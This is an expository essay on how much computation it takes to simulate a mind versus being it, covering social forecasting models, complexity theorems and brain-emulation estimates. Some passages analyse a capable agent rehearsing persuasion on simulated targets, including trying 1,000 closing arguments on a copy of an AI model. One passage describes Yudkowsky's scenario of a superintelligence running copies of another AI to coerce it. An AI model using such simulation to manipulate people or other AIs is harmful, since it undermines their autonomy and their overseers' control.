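# The cost of simulating a weaker mind compared with the cost of being it

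## What it means to simulate a mind, and what the cost is measured against

Simulating a mind means using one system to work out what another will think, say or do. People do it when they rehearse a difficult conversation, and some AI agents now do it before they act. The cost of simulating a mind, compared with the cost of being it, affects how many rehearsals an agent can run. It also affects whether a more capable agent can test ways of influencing a less capable one before using any of them.

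A seller is deciding whether to offer a buyer a price of $90 or $80. The seller first runs a model of the buyer on both offers, which puts the chance of acceptance at 60% for $90 and 90% for $80. The offers are therefore worth $54 and $72 on average, so the seller asks for $80. If the seller had considered only the buyer's most likely reply, it would have expected a yes to both offers and asked for $90. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a small language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained to forecast replies for AI agents. The agent drafts up to four messages, the model lists the likely replies to each with their probabilities and consequences, and the agent picks one to send. In a simulated marketplace, agents playing the customer scored about 273 on a measure of how good a deal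 they got, compared with 180 for agents without forecasts. All the buyers and sellers were language models, so nobody yet knows whether the gain carries over to people.

Others have tried the same procedure for human readers. In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) had a model draft many versions of a message, play the members of its audience, and compare the drafts two at a time. The simulated audiences agreed reasonably well with human raters in five of eight scenarios. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes how public officers can test a draft notice on a set of AI personas before citizens see it. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites work in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline.

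### Simulation, emulation and fidelity

The target is the mind being simulated, and the simulator is the agent or program that predicts or runs it. In AI testing, the target is the model being tested, and the simulator is whatever produces the setting it sees.

A simulator can match a target in two quite different ways. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to copy a human brain in software, give a formal version of the difference. Let the target have an internal state x that changes at each step by some rule f, depending on its inputs I, and let its output O depend on that state:

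x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state and rule F, simulates the target if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. This behavioural simulation predicts what the target says or does without reproducing how it gets there. The second system emulates the target if F is also the same as the target's rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states, so that it reproduces the target's internal processes step by step at some chosen level of detail.

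Some behavioural simulations describe the target's inner life in some detail. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write down what each party to a conversation had seen, believed and intended, and predict the next moves from that record. With these forecasts, most of the agents they tested did better on a set of hard social tasks, by up to 18%. This is still not emulation, because the record is the model's description of someone's beliefs, and the target's brain may produce actions from beliefs in a quite different way.

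Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches its target, and a claim of high fidelity means little without a level of detail and a use. The seller needs only the probability that the buyer will say yes, while someone forging the buyer's emails also needs the spelling mistakes. Fidelity is harder to judge when the target is noisy, because the target would not repeat itself exactly even if someone could rewind it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so even an excellent emulation would drift away from the original. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, a good simulation covers the range of things the target might do, in the right proportions. Those proportions matter in practice. When Pham and colleagues cut their forecasts down to the single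 most likely reply, the customers' score fell from 273 to 244.

### Three levels of detail

Much of the disagreement about cost comes from people having different levels of detail in mind. Three are enough for most purposes.

- Outward behaviour: what the target says and does.
- Internal computation: the steps that take the target from input to output, without the physical stuff that carries them out. For an AI model these are its arithmetic and its stored numbers.
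- Biological process: the ion channels, chemical concentrations and proteins of a living brain, down to single molecules if necessary.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a finer scale of eleven levels, from whole functional modules at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. The computing power a simulation needs rises steeply towards the bottom, but the understanding it needs falls, because a modeller can copy a circuit's parts without knowing what the circuit is for.

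For a digital target, the right rung is obvious. Software that emulates an old computer can reproduce the processor and memory and ignore the electronics without losing anything. Whether the brain has a comparable rung is an open question. It depends on whether the brain has what physicists call scale separation, which means that events at a large scale do not depend on the details of a much smaller one. Lasers have this property, but turbulent fluids do not, so a simulation of turbulence has to include the small scale as well. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, experts generally favoured rungs four to six, which run from networks of firing neurons down to the concentrations of metabolites. Two participants hoped for something coarser, and two suspected that the first emulations would need details of protein complexes. The sample is small and old, and the computing required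 differs greatly across the range of answers.

### How a language model plays a person

Most present-day simulators of people are language models. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how they work. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In a chat, the text is a script that the model continues, with the human's lines inserted between the model's.

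To make the model play someone, the user puts a description of that person, their life story or a transcript of things they have said in the prompt. This works because of how models are trained, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to continue vast numbers of human documents, and doing that well takes some grasp of the people in them. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to favour one character, the helpful assistant.

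A short description does not pick out one individual. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat a pre-trained model as a mixture of speakers. If c is the text so far, u the next utterance and z a possible speaker with particular beliefs and moods, then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The model behaves as if it first drew a speaker who fits the text and then drew something that speaker would say. The prompt "A 45-year-old nurse from Ohio" fits thousands of people, so two runs may produce nurses who disagree about everything else. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point with the game of twenty questions. If a model is asked to think of an object, plays the game, and then generates its final answer twice, it may name two different objects that both fit all its earlier replies, because no object was fixed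 at the start. Kang and colleagues find that longer material, such as a life story or samples of a person's own conversation, narrows the mixture of possible speakers towards a single one.

A given model does much the same arithmetic for each token whether it is playing a toddler or a physicist. The computation needed to produce a line of dialogue therefore depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, and hardly at all on how much thought the line would have required from the person being simulated.

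### Cost ratio and budget share

The statement that a powerful agent can simulate a weak one cheaply might mean either of two things, and people often run them together.

The cost ratio is the cost of simulating a stretch of the target's thought divided by the target's own cost of thinking it. Both costs are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer and FLOP/s is the number per second. For a human target, this requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. The ratio depends on the target, the method and the fidelity, but not on how much computing power the simulator has.

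The budget share is the cost of one simulation divided by the simulator's total resources. If the simulator has k times the target's computing power and runs the target at its normal speed, then

budget share = cost ratio ÷ k

For an agent with 1,000 times the target's computing power, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Cost ratio | Budget share of one run | Runs at the same time |
|---|---|---|
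| 0.01 | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000% | None at normal speed; one run takes 1,000 times as long |

The second row matters most. A cost ratio of 1 means that simulation saves nothing, because the simulator runs an exact copy of a digital target and each copy uses as much compute as the target does. The simulator can still run 1,000 copies at once. Pham and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each message when they built their training data. At that rate, 1,000 copies are enough to try twenty messages in the time the target takes to answer one. That would leave the simulator no resources for its own thinking, but even 1% of its resources is enough to run ten copies.

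Some well-known arguments require only that a simulation use a small share of the simulator's resources. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky imagines a very powerful agent that runs many copies of someone else's AI to influence the original. On this reasoning, the scheme is worthwhile if the resources needed to run the copies are small compared with what the agent stands to gain, even if running a copy takes no fewer resources than being the AI.

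A low cost ratio, by contrast, helps everyone. Two equals with a cost ratio of 1 can each run one copy of the other if they do nothing else. At 0.01, they can each run a hundred. A low ratio even lets the smaller party simulate the larger. The predictor that Pham and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and it forecast the replies of models including Ministral 3 14B, which has more than three times as many.

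### Fixed costs and the cost of each run

Both quantities measure what a run requires, but most simulators also need preparation before the first run, often collecting data. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) describes a project in which researchers interviewed each subject for two hours, about 2,100 hours in all, and gave the transcripts to a language model to play each person. After that, each further question to a simulated person requires one more reply from the model. Preparing a brain emulation would include scanning the entire brain at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, by the workshop's estimate.

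Training is the other large use of computation. Pham and colleagues saved a negotiation partway through, sent the same message from that point 50 times, recorded the responses, and repeated this process until they had 12,247 training examples. After training, one forecast per message replaces the repeated trials.

Whether such preparation is worthwhile depends on the number of predictions needed. Suppose that learning to predict a target takes as much compute as 10,000 of its replies, and that each prediction afterwards takes 1% as much as a reply. An exact copy, if the simulator already has one, needs no preparation but uses the full compute of a reply every time. The trained predictor uses less compute in total only after about 10,100 predictions. Some preparation can also be reused across targets. Pre-training a language model helps it simulate many different people, while an interview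 with one person is of little use for predicting her neighbour.

### What "weaker" can mean

The weaker agent may have less computing power, skill, knowledge or access to the other agent's internals. These limits often occur together, but an agent can have one without the others.

In experiments by Pham and colleagues, greater skill did not require more computing power. On one set of social tasks, their method made smaller errors than a method that averaged 30 sampled continuations (0.133 against 0.151 on a normalised scale), with the same amount of supervised training and about a sixteenth of the tokens. Knowledge of the person being simulated is a third factor. In the Stanford project, simulated people based on an interview gave more accurate answers than those based only on demographic facts. Joon Sung Park, who led the work, compared them to a good friend or a therapist who can guess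 what someone will say. Such a friend may guess better than a stranger without having more brainpower.

Access to internals matters most for exact copies. An agent with 1,000 times an AI model's computing power still cannot run a copy of it without the model's stored numbers. It has to simulate the model's behaviour instead, and a weaker model sometimes predicts its own behaviour better than a stronger model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number it gave would be even or odd. They then trained the more capable GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points. This advantage held for simple features but disappeared on tasks that required reasoning over long outputs, such as writing a story. One possible mechanism is self-simulation,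 which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes as computing the answer internally and then reading the feature off it.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is special access. A rival explanation, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Song and colleagues, is that models predict similar models well, and each model is most similar to itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports special access, finding that a model's explanations of its own answers helped an observer predict it more than explanations from other families of models did. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a case where general knowledge of models gave better predictions than special access. When models forecast how often their own behaviour would flip under a given condition, their forecasts correlated with the truth at only 0.20, even when they could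 see the exact test questions. Predictions based on the average behaviour of the other models, made without querying the model itself, reached 0.37.

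## When a simulation can cost less than the computation it copies

Running an exact copy of a digital mind takes about as much computation as running the original, so a simulator has to find a shortcut to use less. Computer scientists have proved many theorems about when shortcuts exist, but these mostly concern whole classes of problems, so they are of limited use for determining whether a shortcut exists for a particular mind.

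### The overhead of an exact run

The theorems mostly concern the multitape Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on several tapes, moving each tape head at most one cell per step. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can produce the same output as any other machine when given a description of that machine and its input.

A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes and may have to pack the contents of many tapes onto a few. With a naive packing, it spends most of its time moving back and forth along them. In the 1960s Hennie and Stearns found a better packing, which keeps the symbols in current use near the tape head and stores the rest in blocks that double in size with distance. The machine rarely has to move the big blocks, so each block size adds only a constant amount of work per step on average. There are about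 log t block sizes, so simulating a run of t steps takes at most a constant times t log t steps. For a quadrillion steps, log t is about 50. Ordinary computers can jump straight to any memory address, so they usually avoid the logarithmic factor and need a roughly constant number of instructions for each one they simulate.

If a mind is a program, the theorem limits how much more computation it takes to simulate the mind than to be it. Anyone who has the program and its current state can run it with modest overhead. The theorem doesn't show how to get either, which is most of the difficulty when the target is a human.

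### Theorems that rule out shortcuts

The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, shows that more time lets a computer solve strictly more problems. The proof constructs a program, D, that takes the text of any program, runs that program for a limited time with that text as its input, and outputs the opposite answer. Suppose a much faster program, F, always gave the same answers as D. When D is given F's text, it has time to finish simulating F, even with the overhead of simulation, and outputs the opposite of F's answer. The two programs therefore disagree on that input, so no such F exists.

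D is an artificial program, and it is hard to extend the result to problems that people care about. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) describes one of the few successes. The problem is to decide whether a program with nested function calls can get from one state to another, which comes up in software checking. The proof turns any T-step computation into an instance of this problem of size roughly √T. If someone could solve instances of size N in time well below N², they could use fewer than T steps to find the outcome of any T-step computation, which the hierarchy theorem forbids. For most problems that computers can solve reasonably fast, nobody has a proof like this.

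Researchers have often filled the gap with conjectures, some of which have recently failed. The exponential time hypothesis was that satisfiability, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. In *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space $t/\sqrt{\log t}$*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts how algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic posted in October 2026 refuted it. Majumdar notes that lower bounds resting on it are now void. The failure to find a shortcut is weaker evidence that none exists than it seemed a year ago.

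Even a proven bound barely constrains a particular mind. The hierarchy theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, while a person hears a finite number of sentences in a lifetime. In principle, a finite table could list the reply to every one of them. That table would be absurdly large, but the theorem does not rule out a compact predictor either. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) makes the related point that a machine with a single fixed input cannot be assigned to a time complexity class at all. The theory also ignores constant factors, so it does not distinguish a simulation that takes a hundredth of the original's computation from one that takes a hundred times as much, which is the difference that matters to someone budgeting simulations.

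### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most non-trivial processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to their outcome. A clock does have a shortcut, since one division is enough to find where its hand will point after a million ticks. But for some rules that update each cell in a row according to its neighbours, the only known way to get the millionth row is to work through the rows before it.

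*Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out a flaw in the obvious definition of computational irreducibility, which says that the only way to know step n is to go through all the earlier steps. A predictor might go through n − 1 slightly different steps, and the process would then not count as irreducible even though the predictor saved no work. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, avoid this flaw by requiring that every method follow approximately the same path as the step-by-step simulation. They prove that no computation of the nth state of an irreducible process can be faster than simulating it. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) instead compares the computation needed for a whole run with the total for its parts. If getting from step 0 to step 10 takes exactly as much computation as getting from 0 to 5 and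 then from 5 to 10, the process is irreducible, and any shortfall measures how reducible it is.

Even if human thought were irreducible at the level of individual neurons, which none of this shows, the irreducible detail might have no effect on the behaviour a simulator is meant to predict. Nobody can track every molecule in a room, but a thermometer reading is easy to forecast. Similarly, whether a buyer will accept $80 may depend on a few facts about the buyer, even if the exact pattern of firing in the buyer's brain depends on every detail. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) offers some formal support for this, citing work by Reisinger and colleagues as showing that irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents the problem.

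The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. When a person multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper, the answer depends on every digit, but a simulator can use a faster method to predict the correct product with very little computation. It is harder for the simulator to predict which mistake the person will make in the fourth line of working.

### Saving memory by spending time

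A simulator might run short of memory before it runs short of time. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that a multitape Turing machine running for t steps can be simulated in memory proportional to √(t log t). For the previous fifty years, the best general bound was t / log t, only slightly less than t.

The method cuts the run into blocks of b steps. To work out what happened in one block, the simulator needs only the results of a few earlier blocks, and those depend on a few blocks before them, and so on back to the start. It recomputes these results whenever it needs them instead of storing them all. Done in the obvious way, this still takes about t cells of memory, because the simulator holds partial results at every level. An algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz avoids that by adding new values on top of memory already in use, in a way that lets it remove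 them later. Up to a constant factor, the total memory is then

b + (t/b) log b

and a block length of about √(t log t) makes it as small as possible.

For a trillion steps, ignoring constants, that comes to about 6 million cells. But the computation for each block takes time exponential in b, which here means a number of steps with nearly two million digits. The algorithm is therefore useless for simulating a mind efficiently, and Williams lists a more balanced trade between time and memory as an open question.

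The memory saving also has limits. The result covers programs that jump around memory only if their pattern of access is easy to compute in advance. Targets that flip coins are harder still, because the simulator recomputes the same block many times and has to use the same flips each time, so it would have to store them. Ben Daniel found a way to reduce the memory anyway, but only to t / √(log t). For a trillion steps, that saves a factor of about 6, compared with roughly 160,000 for a target without coin flips.

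### Simulating a world that contains the simulator

A persuader who predicts a conversation also takes part in it, so a complete prediction would have to include the persuader. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) studies the extreme version, in which a computer simulates the entire universe that contains it. The paper treats a universe as a computer plus everything outside that computer. One universe simulates another if, for any starting state of the other universe and any future time, its computer can be set up to halt with the other universe's exact state at that time in memory. The definition doesn't limit the computing resources this takes.

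Wolpert first proves that a universe containing a universal computer can simulate any universe whose evolution is computable. Self-simulation is also possible, despite the apparent need for the computer to simulate itself simulating itself without end. A classic theorem by Kleene lets a program use its own text, and Wolpert uses it to construct a program that correctly outputs the state of its whole universe at a chosen time, including its own state.

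But the answer always comes after the moment it describes. If the computer finished in time, its memory at that moment would have to hold a full description of the universe, including that memory and everything outside it, so the description would have to be longer than itself. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer stores the initial state of its surroundings and does nothing but count until the chosen time. Its own state at that moment is then easy to describe, and it works out the state of everything else afterwards.

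The delay applies only to complete descriptions. A seller can forecast a buyer's yes without forecasting every detail of the seller's own calculation.

### Where the savings come from

Most practical reductions in computation come from simulating a mind inexactly. A program that predicts someone's replies can leave out breathing, balance and most of vision. Its designers can also accept some error, as Pham and colleagues did with their small trained predictor. If one offer is far better than another, even a crude forecast ranks them correctly.

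A simulator can also save computation without losing accuracy if it asks many similar questions. The simplest way is to store answers. Maier (2026), in *Knowing the Answer Is Not Solving the Problem*, discusses a paper by Darren Hall that proposes keeping a record of solved problems and their solutions, so that solving becomes as easy as checking. Maier calls the underlying idea "correct, useful and old". Stored answers don't help with new questions, and conversations rarely repeat word for word. But conversations often begin the same way, so a simulator can save the target's state at the point where they diverge and reuse it.

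A simulator with a copy of an AI model might want to try 1,000 different closing arguments on it. Each conversation would start with the same 9,000 tokens and end with 1,000 tokens that differ. We assume that every token takes the same amount of compute.

| Method | Tokens processed | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate conversations | 10,000,000 | 100% |
| Run the opening once, save the state, branch 1,000 times | 1,009,000 | 10.1% |
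| Also stop 800 of the branches after 300 tokens | 449,000 | 4.5% |
| Also use a predictor with a tenth of the cost per token | 44,900 | 0.45% |

Sharing the opening cuts the cost ratio to about 0.1 with an exact copy of the target and no approximation anywhere. In general, for n conversations with a shared part of length S and a separate part of length E, the ratio is

(S + nE) / (n(S + E))

which approaches E / (S + E) as n grows. Sharing can therefore never save more than the shared fraction. If the simulator already has the saved state from an earlier session, it also skips the 9,000 tokens of the opening. That hardly matters for 1,000 branches, but it makes a single trial ten times cheaper.

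The methods in the last two rows of the table sacrifice some accuracy. A conversation that looks lost after 300 tokens may turn around at 800, and a predictor that uses less computation makes mistakes of its own. Sharing an opening causes a subtler problem. If the target's replies involve chance, all 1,000 branches inherit the chance outcomes of that one opening, which may have put the target in an unusually agreeable mood. The branches then show how well each argument works after that opening. To learn how well the arguments work in general, the simulator has to run several openings, which uses some of the computation it saved.

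These methods are easiest to use when the target is digital. Nobody can save a person's state in the middle of a conversation and return to it. A simulator can do that with a model of the person, but the conversations it branches from the saved state are only as accurate as the model.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting the odds

Anyone can state the odds of a fair coin toss exactly, but no amount of computing helps anyone call it correctly more than half the time. The same distinction between knowing the odds and predicting the outcome applies to minds. If a buyer has a 60% chance of accepting an offer, even a perfect simulator that has to answer yes or no will be wrong 40% of the time. Testing its odds means collecting many cases in which it forecast a 60% chance and checking whether about 60% of them came true.

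Someone choosing between two messages usually needs only the odds. If the simulator has to estimate them by repeated trials, this takes more computation than a single run. A hundred runs give an estimate of a 60% chance to within about 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many runs.

Private randomness is the clearest obstacle to predicting an outcome. AI models normally draw their tokens at random, so an exact copy gives the simulator the right probability for each reply but doesn't show which one the model will give. Wolpert represents randomness as an extra input tape of random bits, which the simulator lacks. If the simulator obtains the random seed and runs the same software in the same way, it can reproduce the reply word for word. Agents can also randomise strategically, to make themselves harder to predict.

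Chaos has a similar effect even when the target has no randomness. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so measuring it more precisely extends a forecast only a little. If errors grow tenfold every second, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds three seconds. Weather forecasts reach this limit after about ten days, when historical averages become more reliable. The averages remain useful because chaos often leaves the probabilities of different outcomes stable, although in some chaotic systems those probabilities also change unpredictably. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but it is unsettled whether this affects a whole brain's decisions.

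It probably matters less to a persuader than to someone who only forecasts. A persuader in a live conversation hears each reply and can adjust, so the forecast only has to be accurate until the next reply.

Missing information may be the most common obstacle to prediction, and more computing power does not remove it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a buyer has a rival offer. The buyer accepts 20% of the time with a rival offer and 90% of the time without one. If a simulator can't find out whether there is a rival offer, its best forecast is a 69% chance of acceptance, however finely it models the buyer's brain. Overhearing a phone call that revealed whether there was a rival offer would change the forecast to 20% or 90%.

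### Aaronson's argument about the brain

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, asks in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) whether physics might make some of the information about a brain permanently impossible to obtain. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring one generally disturbs it. If the brain amplifies microscopic quantum events enough to affect decisions, it might be impossible to collect the information needed to predict a person's decisions without interfering with the person.

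A physicist who knows how a quantum state was prepared can calculate probabilities from it, so a predictor could still know the odds of a choice that depended on ordinary quantum chance. Aaronson considers a stronger possibility. Some quantum states, which he calls freebits, might go back to the beginning of the universe without leaving any record elsewhere that would let a predictor work out even their probabilities. Nobody could then know the odds of a choice that depended on freebits.

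Aaronson presents this as a possibility and says he does not know what role amplified quantum events play in the brain. He calls the picture "falsifiable in degrees" because it explains less the longer the delay between the amplification of a freebit and the decision it influences. After amplification, a machine could read the ordinary physical signal and forecast the decision. If the delay turned out to be long, people might be predictable in practice even if freebits exist.

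There are other reasons to doubt that the argument limits simulation much. Freebits could affect only decisions so close to a tie that a microscopic event could tip them, and most choices are probably not that close. A persuader can also work from track records. If people in the buyer's position have accepted nine out of ten such offers, that record is useful whatever the underlying physics. Aaronson could answer that nothing guarantees the next choice will follow the old frequency, but the same is true of most forecasts people rely on.

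A different reply is that a random number generator could serve thinking as well as unpredictable noise does. If that is right, an emulation with artificial noise could behave just as the person might have. It would still not reveal what the person will actually choose next, which Aaronson doubts anyone can predict.

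## How much computing a simulated mind takes

To compare the computing needed to simulate a human mind with the computing needed to be one, we have to estimate how much computing the brain does. Brains do not perform floating-point operations (FLOP), so the estimate has to be of how much computing power a computer would need to do the same job. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Some are of how much would be enough to do anything a person can do, and others are of how much it would take to reproduce the brain's cells or the chemistry inside them.

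### Enough to match what people can do

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) took up the less demanding question of how much computing would suffice for any cognitive task that people can perform, given the right software. Working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes four ways to estimate the amount.

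Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between cells. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike on the neuron that receives it:

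(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The upper figure would be enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, with equations for the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that level of detail unnecessary.

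Brains also learn, and they use slower chemical signals as well as spikes. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range and that the other signals add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed. He says these guesses are uncertain, especially the one about learning. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single detailed neuron model, and a brain made of such networks might need far more computing, about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary, and Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

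The functional method takes the computing that software needs to do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that the classifier would need 100 times more computing to be as good as a person. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. He calls the 1% and the factor of 100 "very made-up". Scaling up from the retina instead gives 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on which model of the retina is used.

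Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computing needed to simulate a brain. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on about 20 watts, the power the brain uses, could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The brain need not compute in that way, so the limit is not strict, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

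The last method compares how much information brains and computers can move. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain is equivalent to at most one V100, a GPU (a chip for parallel arithmetic) that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Several of these ranges overlap around 10¹⁵, but the overlap is weaker evidence for that figure than it looks, because most of the methods have at least one input that could change the answer tenfold or more. A range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ summarizes the evidence better than 10¹⁵ alone.

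### Reproducing the cells

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to emulate a human brain at the three levels of detail their workshop participants thought most plausible.

| Level of detail | What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Which neurons fire, and when | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10²² |
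| Metabolome | The concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ |

The figure for a spiking network is a thousand times Carlsmith's best guess, though both concern neurons that exchange spikes. Much of the gap may come from how often the computer updates each synapse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that simulators typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 10¹⁸ synapse updates a second, even when no spikes arrive. Carlsmith counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less. Programs can also update synapses only when spikes arrive, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the computing for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks in dense networks where many neurons fire at once, and most simulation software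 does not yet support the method well.

The step from 10¹⁸ to 10²² depends more on biology. The simplest spiking model of a neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or at most about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's 86 billion neurons, not counting synapses. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond, or roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Real neurons also have branches that do some processing of their own. To capture this, modellers split each neuron into two to several thousand compartments, each with its own ion channels.

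Nobody knows what level of detail is enough to simulate a mind. The 2008 roadmap's estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s across all the levels it considered, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Computing prices have also fallen more slowly than in the roadmap's faster projection, under which $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019. By Carlsmith's prices, $1 million in 2020 bought about a hundred V100s, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

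### Why 10¹⁵ is not an estimate for copying a person

Carlsmith estimates the computing needed for a system that performs as well as people do, and he places no requirement on its inner workings. He compares the question to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. The steel bridge is good evidence about how many bricks would be enough to carry the traffic, but it does not show the smallest number that would do. The brick bridge also would not be a copy of the steel one.

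A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and excellent software might do the accounts, argue about politics and play chess as well as a particular accountant does. It might also vote for a different party and accept a job that she would refuse. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't rule this out, because the system only has to match her abilities.

A network wired like Ruth's brain takes the same FLOP/s to run as an equally large and active network wired like her neighbour's. If the wiring and the strengths of the synapses are all that make her choices hers, emulating Ruth could take as little computing as emulating a generic brain. If her choices also depend on the chemical state of each synapse, the requirement may be closer to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If the simulator wants only her likely answers to a few questions, far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough. Carlsmith's number is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound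 on the computing needed to simulate a particular person.

Information about Ruth is harder to get. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the author's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

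Collecting the data from a brain would be expensive, even for a small animal. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping all the connections in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and paying people to correct the automated tracing would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Better software is lowering the cost of mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The map would still leave out most of the molecular details that determine how strongly each synapse acts. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

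### Simulations that researchers have run

In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that the simulation had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. He said it is not uncommon for simulations this detailed to run thousands of times slower than real time.

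Other teams have simulated more neurons in less detail. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 vision-related areas in a macaque's cortex, with a patch of one square millimetre for each area. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used the Chinese supercomputer LineShine to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two earlier simulations at human scale.

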